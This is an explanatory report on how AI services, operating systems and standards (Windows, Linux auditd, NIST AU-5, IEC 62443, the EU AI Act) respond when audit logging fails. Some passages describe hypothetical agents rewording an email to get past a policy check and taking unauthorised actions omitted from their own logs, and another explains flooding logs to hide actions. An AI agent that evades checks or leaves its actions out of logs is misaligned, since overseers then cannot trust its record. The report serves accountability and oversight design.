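# Halting AI services when audit logging fails

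## What audit logs are for and how logging fails

An audit log is a record kept so that someone other than a system's operator can later establish what the system did and on whose authority. Banks and hospitals kept such records long before they used AI. Operators of AI services now keep them too, sometimes because the law requires it, as the EU AI Act does for systems it classes as high-risk. Logging software can fail, for example when a disk fills up or a network connection drops, and the AI service can then keep taking requests with no record of what it does with them.

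An operator can respond to a logging failure in several ways. A fail-closed service stops acting when it cannot write a record, while a fail-open service continues. A service in degraded mode continues with some functions switched off, so an agent might still answer questions but no longer send payments. People disagree about which response is right, and much of the disagreement comes from different views of what the log is for.

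### What the record contains

The record of a single prediction can be short: the input, the output, the model version, the time, and who or what made the request. An AI agent needs a longer record because it is a language model that runs tools in a loop. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes that loop. When a message arrives, the software around the model assembles a prompt from the message, the agent's memory and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with a tool call. The software executes the call, adds the result to a list of messages and passes the list back to the model, until the task is done or the loop reaches its limit. That list normally holds the user's messages, the tool calls, their results and the intermediate reasoning, so an agent's audit log can be built from it.

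Authority is harder to record because one person may give a task to an agent that hands part of it to a second agent, which then calls an outside service. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) proposes that every record include this whole chain of delegation, the decision, the policy clauses behind it, identifiers that link the record to related ones, and a cryptographic seal that exposes later changes.

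A missing field can do as much damage as a missing record. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that calls a database. The log records the call but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can tell afterwards what the agent learned. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records holds, nobody can tell from the log whether the system obeyed the rule, however many events the log contains. For example, if payment records have no approval field, nobody can tell from them whether anyone approved the payments. According to Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365*, Microsoft designed the Microsoft 365 audit log to hold only metadata about the use of its AI assistant Copilot, not the text of prompts or responses, which investigators fetch through a separate tool.

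Telemetry consists of the measurements and traces, such as response times and error counts, that engineers keep for running and debugging a service. It often looks like an audit log and may travel over the same equipment, but engineers can tolerate some loss. An engineer who loses one trace in a hundred can still see that the service is slow, while a lender that loses the record of a decision has nothing to show the applicant. Tallam distinguishes audit records from ordinary log entries by their intended reader. Ordinary entries serve a developer during an incident and are not guaranteed to be complete. An audit record has a fixed format and must serve an auditor or regulator who may arrive long afterwards with access to only part of the system.

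### Two example services

Two hypothetical services show how widely log volume can vary. The first is a lender whose credit-scoring model makes 1,000 decisions an hour and logs 20 KB for each (counting a kilobyte as 1,000 bytes). That comes to 20 MB an hour, or about 175 GB a year, which fits on a laptop. The second is a platform that runs AI agents for business customers and logs 2,000 events a second at 50 KB each. That comes to 100 MB a second, 360 GB an hour and 8.64 TB a day, about 18,000 times the lender's volume. If logging fails for one minute, the lender loses about 17 records and the platform loses 120,000.

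### One record on its way to storage

Suppose the lender's model turns down an applicant. An auditor can rely on the record of that decision only after it has passed through the logging pipeline, which creates, transmits, stores and protects log records.

The service may never create the record, and later stages of the logging pipeline cannot make up for that. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering Agent Logging Gaps In Copilot Studio* (2026), Microsoft's platform for building AI agents did not log certain administrative actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, including some that concerned authentication, sharing and logging itself. Microsoft repaired the fault by 5 October, but in March 2026 the platform was again logging two of the four kinds of event inconsistently. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) lists a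 related flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that made it harder for organisations to detect unauthorised access.

If the record exists, it usually goes to a collector, a program that gathers records from applications and forwards them to a sink, where they are written. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open-source telemetry toolkit, and its *Resiliency* page describes what its collector does when the sink is unreachable. The collector holds the data in a memory queue, often of 1,000 batches by default, and retries at lengthening intervals for up to five minutes. Then it drops the oldest data. If the queue fills up sooner, it drops new data to avoid running out of memory. If the collector crashes, it loses everything in memory.

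Those choices apply to any audit records an operator sends through such a collector. In a ten-minute outage, the lender would lose roughly the first five minutes of decisions, about 83 of them, and the 10:14 rejection could easily be among them. If each batch holds 100 events, the platform's queue would fill after 50 seconds, and at most 100,000 of the 1.2 million events in those ten minutes would survive.

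The usual remedy is a spool, local storage that holds log records until the main sink accepts them. In OpenTelemetry's version, the collector writes the queue to disk before sending, so the records survive a crash. But the disk can fail or fill up, and the retry limit still applies. A separate message queue such as Kafka can hold a longer backlog, but it also has a retention limit and can go down.

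A sink can also be reachable but too slow. Elastic, whose database Elasticsearch is often used to store logs, says the most frequent cause of persistent export failures is an undersized cluster. The database cannot index records as fast as they arrive, so the queue backs up and the collector rejects the rest. In Elastic's agent, the queue is off by default, and setting its size has no effect unless the operator also turns it on.

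A wrong setting can do more damage than broken hardware, because one setting may control every machine at once. On 14 November 2024, the network company Cloudflare lost about 55% of the logs it would normally have sent to customers over about three and a half hours. Cloudflare (2024) traced the loss to a bug that gave its log forwarder a blank configuration, in effect an empty customer list. Engineers reverted the change in under five minutes, but by then a fallback had started forwarding all customers' logs, as it did whenever the list was unavailable. The flood of logs created roughly 40 times the usual number of buffers in the next stage, where nobody had configured the protection against this kind of overload. Cloudflare calls the fallback "fail open", which here meant sending too many logs rather than serving customers without logging.

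Storage comes last, along with any protection of the stored records against tampering. On 24 November 2026 the AI cloud provider CoreWeave reported that it was not retaining some audit records in two locations, which left gaps in the history of resource changes and permission updates, according to Pingoru's *CoreWeave* (2026), which relays the company's status page. Tamper protection does little against this kind of loss. Tallam's design links records in a cryptographic chain, so deleting one breaks the chain, but a record lost before it was added leaves no break.

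Any of these faults produces a logging gap, a period or set of actions for which records are missing or incomplete. If somebody notices the gap, the operator can sometimes close part of it by backfill, the reconstruction of missing records from other data. A silent failure is a loss of log records that raises no error or alert, and it can last for weeks. In 2024 a bug in one of Microsoft's internal monitoring agents disrupted the upload of log data from 2 to 19 September, according to the customer notice that Business Insider quoted. Techzine reported that Microsoft began investigating on 6 September and did not fix the problem until 30 September. The losses affected Entra, which manages identities and logins, and, as Cybersecurity Dive reported, the security products Sentinel, Purview and Defender for Cloud. Customer-facing services stayed up the whole time. Such failures probably last longer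 partly because users have no reason to complain. AI companies, including OpenAI, have also lost audit records.

An empty stretch of log looks the same whether the service was idle or logging had failed. Tallam therefore requires an audit store to represent "this record is missing" differently from "nothing happened here", which ordinary log files do not do.

### Why a lost record costs more with AI

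With much ordinary software, an investigator who lacks the record can rerun the program, because the same input gives the same result. The lender can normally reproduce a conventional scoring model's score this way, provided it kept the application data and knows which version was live at 10:14.

Language models do not offer this by default. They usually choose each token, a word or piece of a word, partly at random. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) shows that outputs can still vary with the randomness switched off. Serving systems process several users' requests together, and the lengths of the other requests affect the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Each addition involves rounding, so a different order gives a slightly different sum. Under some default software, the output can vary even when a request runs alone. In one test, a token's score fell from 24.625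 to 24.5 at the 280th step, which changed the ranking of two candidate tokens and the rest of the text. In another test, with 188 queries that asked the model to call a function, two queries (about 1%) led to a different call when only the batch arrangement changed. That rate matters little for chat but more for an agent that moves money.

Qi and colleagues describe two methods that can remove the variation, one of which adds less than 1% to the response time of standard batching. But the guarantee covers only a combination of hardware, software versions and batch size that the operator has fixed and checked beforehand. Neither method can help reconstruct what a service did while running without it.

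An agent's run is hard to reproduce, and the model is only part of the reason. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes a support agent that might answer the same customer message by asking a question, checking the account or recommending escalation to a human. Each step changes what the agent sees next, so a small early difference can change the rest of the run. Web pages and database rows can also change between runs, and fixing the random seed does not prevent that. To replay a run, an investigator would need the exact text the model received, the documents it retrieved, the tools available at the time, every tool's output, the model version and the state of the random-number generator. A good audit log contains nearly the same information, so losing the log means losing most of what an investigator would need to reconstruct it.

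An incomplete log can also mislead. Nian and colleagues imagine a log that shows an agent reading customer records and then sending an email. It omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, ran into a policy check, changed the wording and obtained a human's approval on the second attempt. From the two surviving entries, nobody can tell whether the agent followed the rules or worked around them. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes two histories that leave identical logs. In one, the agent took two authorised actions. In the other, it also took an unauthorised action, which was left out of the log written by the agent and its own team. Telling the two histories apart requires an independent record, such as the log of a gateway through which every relevant action must pass.

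An operator can reconstruct some of what happened from the output alone. Nian and colleagues describe a method that plants faint statistical signals in the text as each agent writes it. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. In a harder test that removed all agent identifiers, attribution was only 22–24% accurate. The operator must have planted the signals in advance, and even then the signals cannot show whether the agents followed policy.

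### Preventing harm and tracing it

Audit logs mainly help people respond to harm after it happens, rather than prevent it. A filter can block an email full of customer data, but a log entry can only help people discover the leak, find out who was responsible and repair what they can after the email is sent. This is why the right response to a logging failure is open to argument.

If the log prevents nothing, halting the service when logging fails causes certain harm now to avoid possible harm later. During an hour's logging outage, the lender would make 1,000 unrecorded decisions, most of which nobody would ever contest, while stopping would make 1,000 applicants wait. Cloud companies commonly keep services running when logging fails. On 30 October 2026, the database host Supabase reported delayed and missing logs in several regions, but stated in *Logs degraded in multiple regions* that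 databases and programming interfaces were unaffected.

One reason to halt a service when logging fails is that some harms come to light only through records. Without them, an applicant whom the model wrongly rejected may never be able to show it. Logs also help prevent harm, because security teams run live alarms on them, and an attack they would have stopped at the first alert can continue if logging stops. If a service is known to keep running without logs (failing open), attackers have a reason to break the logging first. But if it halts instead (failing closed), anyone who can fill the log disk can shut it down.

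The classic principles of computer security do not settle whether a service should stop when its logging fails. Tallam draws on the list by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, which includes both fail-safe defaults and compromise recording. Tallam applies fail-safe defaults as a rule that no action proceeds unless every applicable control has positively done its part. If the recorder counts as a control, the service should stop when the recorder fails. Compromise recording is the idea that a system that cannot prevent a breach should at least record it reliably. This makes the log the fallback when prevention fails, but it gives little guidance on what to do when logging itself fails.

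Tallam's design sends the finished record last, after the enforcement points have reported what they did. If the write fails then, the payment has already gone out, and refusing to act protects only later payments. A stricter design, record-before-act, lets an action start only after a record of it is safely stored, so every action waits for the log. The lender makes one decision every 3.6 seconds, so a delay of a few milliseconds would hardly affect it. The platform would need confirmation of 2,000 records a second, and a one-second stall would hold up 2,000 events, some of them in the middle of tasks that an agent cannot safely leave half done.

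## What operating systems and security standards do when auditing fails

Decades before anyone ran AI services, operating system makers had to decide what a computer should do when its audit log fails. Operating systems record logins, file access and changes to user rights rather than prompts and model outputs, but the choice is the same. One early answer was to halt the whole machine, which Windows and Linux can still do, although neither does so by default.

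### Where the halt rule came from

In the 1980s the US Department of Defense published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria (TCSEC) to grade computer security. Class C2 covered systems that could hold individual users accountable for their actions, which requires an audit log. According to Microsoft's *Audit*, a reference page for Windows 10 and 11, certification under C2 and under the TCSEC's international successor required a system to prevent auditable events it could not log, and Microsoft chose to meet this requirement by halting the machine.

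That successor, the Common Criteria (2022), leaves more room than Microsoft's page suggests. It is a catalogue of requirements from which the author of a product's security specification chooses, and evaluators then check the product against the specification. Five of the requirements, the family FAU_STG, deal with audit storage:

- FAU_STG.1: the product stores its audit data in a stated place, on the product itself or elsewhere.
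- FAU_STG.2: the product protects stored records from unauthorised deletion, and either prevents or detects unauthorised changes.
- FAU_STG.3: a stated amount of audit data survives a full disk, a failure or an attack.
- FAU_STG.4: the product takes a stated action when the stored data exceeds a set limit.
- FAU_STG.5: the product takes a stated action when the storage is full.

When audit storage is full, the author must choose one of three actions. The product can keep working but ignore new events, overwrite the oldest records, or prevent audited events except those of an authorised user with special rights. Without that exception, nobody could reset the system. The author can add further actions, such as alerting an administrator. According to the application notes, ignoring events keeps the product available but lets people act without being accountable.

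A product can therefore be certified without ever halting. Halting is compulsory only when a customer or government requires the "prevent" option, usually through a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product. The Controlled Access Protection Profile (CAPP) carried class C2 over into the Common Criteria. According to the *auditd.conf* manual page on man.cx, CAPP requires a Linux system to deny access to its resources if it cannot create an audit trail.

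Older documents cite the rule for full storage as FAU_STG.4. It became FAU_STG.5 when the 2022 version added a requirement on storage location and moved the others up by one. In the 2022 application notes, the headings for FAU_STG.4 and FAU_STG.5 are swapped. The newest edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (May 2026), keeps the 2022 numbers and names.

FAU_STG.5 applies when storage is full, so it does not cover a service that cannot reach a remote sink with free space. Under FAU_STG.3, how much time a guarantee covers depends on the volume of records. The Common Criteria notes give the example of 100,000 records, which would cover 100 hours of the lender's credit decisions but only 50 seconds of the agent platform's events.

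### Windows: CrashOnAuditFail

In Windows, the halt depends on an entry named CrashOnAuditFail in the registry, the system's database of settings. Microsoft's *CrashOnAuditFail*, written for Windows 2000, defines three values:

- 0: the feature is off, and Windows keeps running when it cannot record a security event. This is the default.
- 1: the feature is on, and Windows halts when it cannot record an event in its Security log.
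- 2: the feature is on and has halted the machine. Only administrators can log on.

An administrator chooses between 0 and 1, while Windows itself sets the value to 2. Suppose an administrator has chosen 1 and has also told Windows never to overwrite old events. A failure then runs as follows:

1. The Security log reaches its maximum size, or the queue of events waiting to enter it reaches its limit.
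2. Another auditable event occurs. Windows cannot record it, so it sets the value to 2 and halts with the message "STOP: C0000244 {Audit Failed}".
3. After a restart, Windows lets only administrators log on. This is the Common Criteria exception for an authorised user in practice.
4. An administrator archives the log, clears it and sets the value back to 1. Ordinary users can then log on again.

Microsoft lists archiving the log as optional, so an administrator in a hurry can clear it and destroy the records that the halt had protected.

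The halt is also abrupt, and Microsoft warns that it can irreparably damage the operating system, applications or data. The file system stays consistent, but an application's data files may be unusable after the restart. On the agent platform, a sudden halt could also stop an agent after it has sent a payment but before it has recorded doing so. The agent might then send the payment again after the restart.

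The feature is still available in Windows 10 and 11 and is off by default on both workstations and servers. It covers only the Windows Security log, so if the lender's model writes its decisions to a separate database and that database fails, Windows keeps running regardless of the CrashOnAuditFail setting. An operator who wants the model to stop has to build the shutdown into the service.

Such a control can itself fail, as two faults in Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2 show. In the first (KB 2492505), Windows did not halt when the disk that held the log was full. According to Microsoft, Windows treated "disk is full" and "log is full" as separate events, and only a full log triggered the halt. An administrator who tested the feature by filling the log to its size limit would have seen Windows halt correctly and missed the fault.

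The other fault (KB 2546548) stopped machines unnecessarily. Administrators had set Windows to archive the Security log automatically whenever it filled up, which should have made room for new events. But according to Microsoft, the logging service issued the stop code before it made the backup, so the computer crashed. The corrected version halts the computer only if the backup fails. The repaired files for the two faults date from January and July 2011, more than a decade after Windows 2000 offered the feature.

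### Linux: separate settings for the disk and the kernel

In Linux, the kernel, the core of the operating system, generates audit records and passes them to auditd, a background program that writes them to disk. Each has its own failure settings. Steve Grubb, who wrote auditd's manual page, explained on a mailing list that the kernel setting covers only kernel failures and that auditd's configuration file controls the rest (Grubb, 2013, *What constitutes -f failure?*).

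That file has four relevant settings. The manual recommends values for systems under the strict CAPP rule:

| Setting | When it applies | Recommended action under CAPP |
|---|---|---|
| space_left_action | Free space falls below a first threshold | Email an administrator |
| admin_space_left_action | Free space falls below a second, lower threshold | Switch to single-user mode |
| disk_full_action | No space is left | Switch to single-user mode or halt |
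| disk_error_action | A write to the disk fails | Warn, switch to single-user mode or halt, depending on local policy |

Single-user mode restricts the machine to someone at its console, so an administrator can repair it while everyone else waits. The manual also lists milder actions. The "ignore" and "syslog" actions leave the machine running, with at most a warning in the general system log. "Rotate" deletes the oldest audit files to make room, but is not available for disk errors. "Exec" runs a script the administrator chooses. "Suspend" stops auditd from writing records but leaves the machine running, so a server with disk_full_action set to "suspend" is fail-open.

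The two thresholds help only if they leave enough time to act. Suppose each of the two example services keeps its log on a 100 GB disk and sets the first threshold at 25% free space. When the warning goes out, the lender has about 52 days left and the platform has 250 seconds. An email is enough for the lender, but the platform would need a script that moves old records elsewhere without waiting for a person.

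The log can be incomplete even when the system halts correctly. By default, auditd forces records onto the disk only at intervals. This is faster, but a crash can destroy records that auditd has already accepted. Where auditing must be strict, man.cx recommends forcing every write onto the disk immediately. It also recommends giving the audit log its own disk partition so that no other program can use up the space.

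Administrators control the kernel's response with the command auditctl and its option -f, which the manual page *auditctl(8)* describes. The option takes three values, and ManKier's *audit_set_failure* explains what each one does:

- 0 (silent): the kernel skips the record, reports nothing and continues.
- 1 (printk, the default): the kernel writes the record to its own message log, from which it normally reaches the general system log.
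- 2 (panic): the kernel stops the machine, so that nobody can use it while it is losing audit events.

The kernel applies this setting when it cannot pass records to auditd, runs out of memory, exceeds the administrator's rate limit, or has too many records waiting. By default, only 64 records can wait, though the kernel waits up to 60 seconds for room. According to *auditctl(8)*, administrators of secure environments will probably want the value 2.

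A Linux machine is therefore fully fail-closed only if an administrator has changed both the auditd and kernel settings. If disk_full_action is set to "halt" but the kernel is still at its default, the machine stops when the disk fills but keeps running if auditd crashes. As on Windows, these settings apply to an AI service's own log only if the service writes its records through the operating system's audit system.

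### NIST's control AU-5

Later security standards mostly ask operators to notice the failure and choose a response. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for US federal systems. NIST also publishes baselines, the sets of controls that a system of low, moderate or high impact should start from. Control AU-5 covers audit logging failures, and it has five optional additions, which NIST calls enhancements. CSF Tools' *AU-5* shows which baselines include each part:

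| Part | What it requires | Security baselines |
|---|---|---|
| AU-5 | Alert chosen people within a chosen time, and take any further actions the organisation has chosen | Low, moderate, high |
| AU-5(1) | Warn when log storage reaches a chosen percentage of its capacity | High |
| AU-5(2) | Send real-time alerts for chosen kinds of failure | High |
| AU-5(3) | Reject or delay network traffic above limits that reflect log storage capacity | None |
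| AU-5(4) | Shut down fully, shut down partly or enter a degraded mode after chosen failures, unless an alternate logging capability exists | None |
| AU-5(5) | Provide an alternate logging capability | None |

The further actions in the basic control can include overwriting the oldest records, shutting down the system or no longer generating records. An organisation can also choose to do nothing beyond the alert. A federal agency can therefore meet even the high baseline with a system that keeps running without its audit log, as long as the right people are alerted in time. NIST's separate baselines for industrial systems follow the same pattern.

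AU-5(4) is for organisations that want more than an alert when logging fails, and it allows a partial shutdown or a degraded mode as well as a full shutdown. According to myctrl.tools' *AU-5(4) Shutdown On Failure*, these lesser responses may be better when the failure is not severe enough to justify stopping a system that supports an organisation's core work. The agent platform could use one of them to keep answering questions while it blocks payments.

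The exemption for an alternate logging capability probably matters more in practice than the shutdown. A service that writes to a local spool when it loses its main sink still has a log, so AU-5(4) does not require it to stop. But the control does not specify how long the alternative must last or how complete its records must be. Under AU-5(5), the organisation decides that too. A spool large enough for a ten-hour outage would take 200 MB for the lender and 3.6 TB for the platform. Once the spool is full, the exemption no longer applies, and the operator must again choose between stopping the service and running it without a log.

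### Military and civilian guides disagree

Some organisations have made the halt compulsory. The US military publishes Security Technical Implementation Guides (STIGs), which set out how to configure the products it uses. The June 2015 guide for Windows Server 2012 required administrators to set CrashOnAuditFail to 1 (STIG Viewer, *The operating system must shut down by default upon audit failure*, 2015). Inspectors had to report any other value as a medium-severity fault.

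The rule's title includes an exception in brackets, "unless availability is an overriding concern". If a server qualified for this exception and its log storage was full, it still had to keep generating records where possible and overwrite the oldest. If it lost contact with a central log server, it had to queue records locally until the connection returned, and someone was then supposed to reconcile the two copies. ATO Pathways' *Shutdown System When Auditing Failures Occur* lists rules of the same form for Microsoft's database SQL Server and for the infrastructure software Nutanix AOS.

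Under the military's guidance for databases, the application's owner decides whether to claim the exception, but the authorising official, who accepts the risk of running the system, has to agree. According to ATO Pathways, most of the exempt systems will probably be in MAC I, the military's highest category of mission importance. If so, the halt applies mainly to systems that the military can more easily do without for a while. This arrangement makes a named person responsible for deciding, before a failure happens, whether the system may run without a log.

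For some products, the military reverses the default. STIG Viewer's *Trend Micro TippingPoint IDPS Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2024) covers a device that detects and blocks network attacks. The guide treats shutdown after an audit failure as a last resort because the device performs a critical security function. An AI operator might reason the same way about a filter that screens an agent's actions. Halting the filter makes things worse if the agent can carry on without it, but this argument is much weaker if the agent has to stop whenever the filter does.

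The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a nonprofit that publishes widely used security benchmarks, instead recommended turning the Windows halt off. Tenable's *Set 'Audit'* reproduces an older benchmark that sets the halt to "Disabled" on the grounds that it can cause unplanned system failures, damage data and give attackers a way to force a shutdown. Tenable's *1.2.10 Audit*, from another older benchmark, also checks that the halt is off.

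CIS does accept halting on some systems. According to its stricter "Level 2" benchmark for Red Hat Linux, in Tenable's *CIS Red Hat EL8 Server v2.0.0 L2*, detecting unauthorised access and proving who did what matter more than availability in high-security settings. A later version, described in Tenable's *CIS Red Hat EL8 Server v3.0.0 L2*, calls for single-user mode or a halt when a disk is full or has an error. CIS may accept halting on Linux partly for technical reasons. Linux can warn an administrator twice before the disk is full and then fall back to single-user mode, while the Windows feature stops the machine without an orderly shutdown.

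ATO Pathways' Linux rule *Configure auditd Disk Full Action when Disk Space Is Full* recommends single-user mode, but directs administrators to choose a different setting for systems that need availability more than a record of every action. The guides are therefore more alike than their defaults suggest. They differ mostly in who has to justify a departure from the default. Under the 2015 military rule, administrators who wanted to keep the server running had to justify it.

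### Industrial systems put essential functions first

Stopping a controller in a chemical plant could injure people, because the controller may have to keep a valve closed or a pump running. Part 4-2 of IEC 62443, the international standard series on the security of industrial control systems, sets requirements for the systems' components. Requirement CR 2.10 covers failures in creating, sending or storing audit records. When such a failure occurs, components must protect essential services and functions, according to *IEC 62443 4-2*, a paraphrase of the requirements in TU Wien's research data repository.

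CR 2.10 applies unchanged at all four of the standard's security levels, so it does not add a duty to halt for plants that need the strongest security. The paraphrase mentions overwriting old records, stopping log generation and alerting staff as possible responses, and notes that the first two can destroy forensic evidence. The neighbouring requirement, CR 2.9, calls for safeguards that keep a component from failing when its audit storage fills up. At the two highest levels, the component must also be able to warn staff before the storage is full.

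The protection covers only essential functions, so a controller could run in a degraded mode, keeping its safety functions running but refusing configuration changes until logging returned. *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft from the European electrotechnical standards body CENELEC, would modify CR 2.10 as part of a wider revision to fit the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

*Response to audit processing failure* (Hsiao and Wu, 2022), a draft guideline, applies the CR 2.10 requirement to a version of Linux for industrial equipment. In its example settings, auditd emails an administrator when free space drops below 75 MB. If the disk fills up or fails, auditd sends a warning to the system log and the machine keeps running. If the system log is on the same disk, the warning may also be lost.

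The example also keeps only six log files of 30 MB each and deletes the oldest as new ones start, so the machine never holds more than 180 MB of audit records. A quiet industrial device might take a long time to fill that space, but the lender's records would fill it in nine hours and the platform's in less than two seconds. An AI operator who copied these settings without changing the sizes would keep the service running but lose nearly all of its audit records.

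### Can an attacker flood the log to force a shutdown?

Microsoft warns that an attacker could flood the Security log with login events to trigger the Windows halt and take the server offline. Without the halt, the main danger is that people can deny what they did, such as a backup operator who denies restoring data. Tenable reproduces the warning in the CIS benchmark, but neither company cites an actual attack.

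AI services may be easier to flood than ordinary servers, because users control much of what goes into each record. The platform's average event takes 50 KB. If a customer pastes in 1 MB of text and the service logs all of it, that request takes as much space as 20 average events. About 100,000 such requests would fill a 100 GB spool, and an automated client could send them without breaking into anything.

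Defenders of halting can reply that flooding the log also works against the alternatives. If a system overwrites its oldest records, an attacker can break in and then flood the log until the evidence is gone. If it ignores new events once the log is full, the attacker can flood the log first and then act unrecorded. Halting lets the attacker cause an outage, but people notice outages, and a halt doesn't erase evidence or hide later actions.

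The military guide for the TippingPoint device discourages shutdown, but overwriting old entries can destroy audit records. According to STIG Viewer, the device's audit log holds 1,000,000 rows, after which new entries replace the oldest. An attacker who could generate 1,000 entries a second would replace the whole log in about 17 minutes. At the same rate, replacing the separate events log, which holds at least 30,000,000 rows, would take more than eight hours.

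This reply is convincing when the evidence matters more than the service, but weak when the attacker wants an outage, as in an attack on a hospital or a power grid. It also doesn't help the lender's applicants, who would have to wait through a shutdown someone else caused.

Operators can also make flooding harder, whichever response they choose. Larger storage, early warnings and automatic archiving give staff more time to find and block the source. Under AU-5(3), the system also slows or rejects traffic before the log fills up. If all users shared one limit, an attacker could use it up and shut out everyone else, which is itself a denial of service. With separate limits, a customer who floods the agent platform's log would lose only their own access, although an attacker with many accounts could still get around the limits. Some databases and servers can also refuse individual requests that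 they cannot record, so failing closed no longer requires halting the whole machine.

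## What the EU AI Act's logging duties mean during an outage

Most security standards let an operator choose how a system responds when logging fails. The EU AI Act is binding law and requires logging for high-risk AI systems, the permitted systems with the strictest duties, but its articles on logging do not mention logging failures. Whether a system must be halted during an outage depends on what the Act means by a system that can record events, conforms to the law or presents a risk.

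The Act splits its duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and a deployer uses it. A lender that buys a credit-scoring model from a software company is a deployer, while one that builds and uses its own model is both a provider and a deployer.

### Duties to record, keep and monitor

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and help the deployer monitor its operation. The article does not list the events, so the provider has to work out which ones matter. It also does not specify which records would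 settle a given claim about a system, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out.

The Act sets more specific logging requirements for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. Their logs must show at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input data led to a match and who verified the result.

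Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. AESIA's *Records guide* (2025), non-binding guidance from Spain's AI supervisor, reproduces both rules. If a software company hosts the lender's model and holds all the records, the software company must keep them. Regulated financial firms keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

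Both rules apply only to logs that the system has "automatically generated". If the service never creates a record during an outage, there is nothing to keep, and only Article 12 can apply. If the service creates a record and an overloaded collector drops it, somebody has failed to keep it. On a literal reading, dropping the record is the clearer breach, although an auditor is missing the same information either way. A court might refuse to draw that distinction.

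### When the duties start

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law signed on 8 July 2026. Articles 12, 19, 20 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I. The legislators postponed the duties because technical standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up their supervisory authorities.

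For AI in machinery, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Many older systems will be exempt from the duties. If a system is already on the market or in service when the duties start, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. The cutoff applies to the first unit of each type and model, so a vendor that sells its first copy of a credit model in November 2027 could still sell identical copies in 2029 without complying with Article 12. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

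The original text of the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", which is an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Using a credit model to screen job applicants would probably count, but replacing a failed log disk would not.

### Does a system without a working log still conform?

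The argument for a compulsory halt depends on Article 20. According to the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider with reason to consider that its system does not conform to the Act must "immediately take the necessary corrective actions" to bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate".

On a strict reading, a logging outage triggers the provider's duty to act. Article 12 requires the system's logging to enable the recording of relevant events "over the lifetime of the system", which includes outages. Logging cannot do this when the disk is full, so the system fails a legal requirement. The provider must act immediately once it has reason to consider that the system fails the requirement.

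A provider does not necessarily have to halt its AI system when logging fails. Article 20 also allows the provider to bring the system back into conformity, so a provider that restarts a crashed log collector within ten minutes arguably complies. Disabling the system becomes the appropriate action when the provider cannot restore logging soon, but the article does not set a time limit.

The strict reading is strongest for remote biometric identification, because the logging must provide for "recording of the period of each use" and a search made during a logging outage has no recorded period.

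The opposing reading is that Article 12 concerns what a system can do by design. A car with a blown headlight still has its approved design, even if the driver may not take it out at night. Likewise, on this reading, a full disk leaves the AI system's design unchanged, and any duty to stop has to come from the rules on use. The *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) written to support Article 12, takes a similar approach. It requires providers to design and build the system so that it can technically record events automatically throughout its life cycle.

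The rest of the Act gives this reading some support, because the legislators said explicitly when people must stop using a system. Article 26 prohibits a public authority from using a system if it finds that the system is not in the EU database. Under the same article, police who search recorded footage for a suspect must stop if a judge or other authority refuses permission. They must also document each use of such a system in the case file. The Act has no comparable sentence forbidding the use of a system whose automatic log has failed.

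Article 15 of the original Act also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. That would make little sense if every fault made a system unlawful. The strict reading would also be impractical. A provider that takes corrective action under Article 20 must inform its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers, so a vendor with 500 customers would have to notify them whenever a log collector dropped a few records.

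But the design reading goes too far if it requires the capability only on the day of sale, because the words "over the lifetime of the system" would then have no effect. Some logging failures also show that the provider never built the capability properly. Microsoft's platform for building AI agents failed to log certain administrative actions for weeks in 2025, and customers could not have fixed that by freeing disk space. A logger that loses records under ordinary load has the same kind of defect.

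The design reading is probably right about short faults, and the strict reading is probably right about product defects. The useful test for a product defect is whether the same failure would happen to other customers under normal conditions. If one lender forgot to renew its storage contract, the vendor's product still conforms, but if the vendor's software silently drops records whenever the network slows down, every copy has the defect and Article 20 applies to all of them.

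No court has chosen between the readings, because the duties do not apply yet. Under the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's guidelines must now cover Article 26 as well as Articles 8 to 15, but the same item does not mention Article 20. The guidelines could therefore clarify what Article 12 requires and when deployers must stop. AESIA's guide recommends redundant servers, regular checks for errors and a named person who keeps the record system running reliably, but it does not advise stopping a system because logging has failed.

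### When a deployer must suspend use

The European Commission's *Article 26* does require a deployer to suspend use of a system, but only if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority that enforces the Act, without undue delay.

The definition of "risk" here comes from EU product law. A system presents a risk if it can harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights to a degree beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose and foreseeable conditions of use. A logging failure alone does not meet this test. For example, the lender's model gives the next applicant the same score whether or not anyone records it.

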